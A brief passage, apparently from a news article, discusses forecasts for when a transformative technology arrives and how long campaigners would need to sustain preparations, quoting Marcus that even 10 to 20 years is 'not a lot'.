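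If the earlier dates are right, public attention in 2026 might last until the technology arrives, but there would be little time to prepare. If the date is 2050, today's campaigners will have to maintain their preparations for 24 years, through six American presidential elections. Marcus, who thinks the shortest forecasts are badly wrong, says even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot".
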